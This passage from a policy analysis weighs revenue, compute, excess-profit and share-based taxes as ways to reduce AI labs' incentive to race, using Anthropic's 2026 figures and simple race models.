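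Digital services taxes work the same way, but usually on a smaller part of the prize. Britain's tax, which began in 2020, covers revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It is unclear how much of a chatbot's revenue would count. Companies can't avoid the tax by moving profits abroad, because it depends on where their users are. But if Britain accounted for 5% of a lab's sales, a 2% tax would take only 0.1% of its worldwide revenue (own arithmetic). Other governments may also object. Canada dropped a 3% tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

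Senator Brian Schatz's draft tax on AI companies' revenue comes closer to a dominance tax. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that his office called it a "progressive non-deductible excise tax". If the rate rises with a company's revenue, the winner would pay a higher rate than the losers, and the government wouldn't need to measure profit. Making it non-deductible also strengthens it. For a company that pays 21% corporate tax, a non-deductible tax of 3% costs as much as a deductible one of 3.8% (own arithmetic).

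### What would Anthropic pay?

According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Casar's 3% tax on revenue would have come to $489 million. Wyden hasn't chosen an exact rate for his compute tax, but a 3% tax on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending, passed on to Anthropic in full, would have cost it $269 million.

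Serving customers accounted for up to 27% of Anthropic's compute spending, or $2.4 billion, which is 15% of revenue. If serving them had no other costs and Anthropic couldn't raise its prices, a 3% revenue tax would reduce its gain from each additional dollar of sales from 85 cents to 82 cents, or by about 3.5%. If the prize consists entirely of such sales, the tax is equivalent to a 3.5% prize tax.

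With the earlier assumptions about how labs combine compute and talent, a 3% tax on compute would raise the cost of effort by 1.8%. In the race between three labs for a prize of 900, the two taxes would have the following effects (own arithmetic):

| | No tax | Tax on revenue | Tax on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tax for the half-year at 3% | 0 | $489 million | $269 million |
| Total racing effort at 3% | 600 | 579 | 589 |
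| Rate that would halve racing effort | – | 43% | 217% |

Neither tax would make much difference at 3%. The revenue tax does slightly better because it applies to the whole prize in this example, while the compute tax covers only one input. But labs would respond to the revenue tax only if they expected it to last until they collected the prize. If Anthropic could pass half of the revenue tax on to customers, the tax would reduce the prize by only 1.8%. Sellers could also absorb part of the compute tax while chips were scarce.

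Labs don't seem alarmed by rates like these. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models.

### Profit taxes and profits abroad

The ordinary corporate tax does little to discourage racing because companies can deduct so much of their spending. Ramzanali cites estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Alphabet's effective tax rate was 7.9%, Meta's 3.6%, Microsoft's 2.4% and Amazon's 1.4%, compared with the statutory rate of 21%. The winner of the race might pay much closer to the full rate on its prize if it stopped investing so heavily, because it would then have fewer deductions.

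A winner could also move its profits abroad. If it deducted research in a high-tax country and collected the prize in a low-tax one, the tax system would subsidise the race. Suppose three profitable companies deduct their costs at 21% in the United States and would pay 5% on the prize elsewhere. After tax, each unit of effort costs them 0.79 and each unit of the prize is worth 0.95, so total effort rises from 600 with no tax to 722. A minimum tax of 15% on the prize would lower it only to 646 (own arithmetic).

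The global minimum tax, which more than 130 countries and territories agreed on in 2021, applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least 750 million euros. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profits in one country, that country or another can collect the difference. In January 2026, governments agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from most of these rules, though countries may still top up the tax on profits earned within their own borders. The tax also exempts profit equal to a small percentage of payroll and physical assets, so a company could shield some profit by building data centres in a low-tax country.

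The real subsidy is probably smaller than in the example. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, and a subsidiary that owns a technology has to pay for developing it or buy it at a market price. But the market price of a half-finished AI system depends on its chance of winning the race, so a tax authority would struggle to prove that the company had set the price too low.

### What is a normal profit?

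An excess-profits tax applies only to profit above a normal level, which governments have defined in different ways. During the Second World War, American companies could define it as their average earnings from 1936 to 1939 or as a percentage of their invested capital. In 2022, the European Union asked its members to tax fossil-fuel companies at 33% or more on profit above 120% of their recent average.

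Neither definition suits AI labs. Under the first, a start-up that has only made losses has no normal profit, so the tax would apply to all the profit it made. Under the second, every additional data centre raises the amount of profit exempt from tax. If the normal return is 10% and the tax rate 50%, spending another $1 billion on a data centre saves the winner $50 million in tax each year (own arithmetic). Salaries don't count as invested capital, so the tax would favour spending on compute over spending on staff.

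For a race, the ideal normal profit is what a losing lab earns, because that makes the tax a dominance tax. Suppose two labs compete, the winner earns 60 and the loser earns 20. A 50% tax on profits above the normal level has the following effects, with the risk of catastrophe calculated as in the earlier two-lab example, where danger costs the labs nothing (own arithmetic):

| Normal profit | Winner keeps | Loser keeps | Fall in the winner-loser gap | Risk of catastrophe |
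|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 60 | 20 | – | 39% |
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 50% | 39% |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 28% |
| 40 | 50 | 20 | 25% | 35% |

If the government sets the normal level too low, the tax still reduces the gap but no longer makes labs more careful, because the loser pays too. If it sets the level too high, part of the winner's advantage is not taxed.

The legal scholar Reuven Avi-Yonah has proposed a corporate tax that exempts normal returns and charges steeply rising rates on larger profits, partly to limit the power of very large companies. A start-up would reach the top rate only by winning the race, so for start-ups the tax would work much like a dominance tax. A company like Alphabet might already pay the top rate on its advertising profits, in which case it would pay the same rate on any AI profits whether or not it won. A government could instead base the rate on market power,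 but it would then have to define the AI market, where the leader changes often and depends on who is measuring.

Profit is also hard to measure. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, according to Hindustan Times, while Zvi puts its cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. Most of the net loss arose because investors valued the company more highly, which increased what it owed to holders of notes that convert into shares.

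### Taxing shares instead of profits

Investors can receive much of the prize before a lab makes any profit, because share prices reflect the profits they expect. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group that Leddy cites, suggests taxing such gains as they build up or when the owner's heirs receive them. Taxing them as they build up would collect money while labs still needed investors and courts, but the tax base would be volatile. A 5% tax on Anthropic's whole value would have fallen from $100 billion to $75 billion in that week (own arithmetic).

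A tax paid in shares doesn't require the government to know what a company is worth. Senator Bernie Sanders got the idea from an article by two law professors, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require each company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue enough new shares to give the government half of the company. The tax would cover Nvidia, Dell and Tesla as well as AI developers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026).

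A public stake doesn't slow a race that labs fund with money they already have, because the government bears its share of the costs. Sanders's bill would slow a race funded by selling new shares, because a lab would have to give the government a free share for every share it sold to investors. If a lab sold new shares for 10 and spent the money on research, its private owners would bear the whole cost but receive only half of what the research earned, so the research would have to earn more than 20 for them to gain. When labs fund the race this way, the bill therefore works like a 50% tax on the gross prize, and would cut total effort in the three-lab example from 600 to 300 (own arithmetic).

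Labs could avoid this by borrowing, since the government, as a shareholder, would then bear half of the repayments. Anthropic could use the money it has already raised. The rule also covers shares that companies give to employees, so it would make paying researchers in stock more expensive. That part of the bill is a tax on effort because it falls on hiring talent, which a compute tax does not cover, though labs with enough cash could pay higher salaries instead.

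Large technology companies would have to split off their AI businesses, and only the new companies would owe the tax. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that the bill also has rules against moving offshore to avoid the tax. According to Reason, the AI businesses could no longer share staff or financing with other companies. A lab inside a profitable company would then lose its parent's funding, and probably the chance to deduct its losses from its parent's profits. The split might slow such labs more than the tax would.

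The government could also use its votes to slow a lab directly. An independent commission would choose directors for each company, who could put public safety ahead of the company's financial interests. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competing companies' conduct, so it apparently couldn't use them to get all the labs to slow down together.
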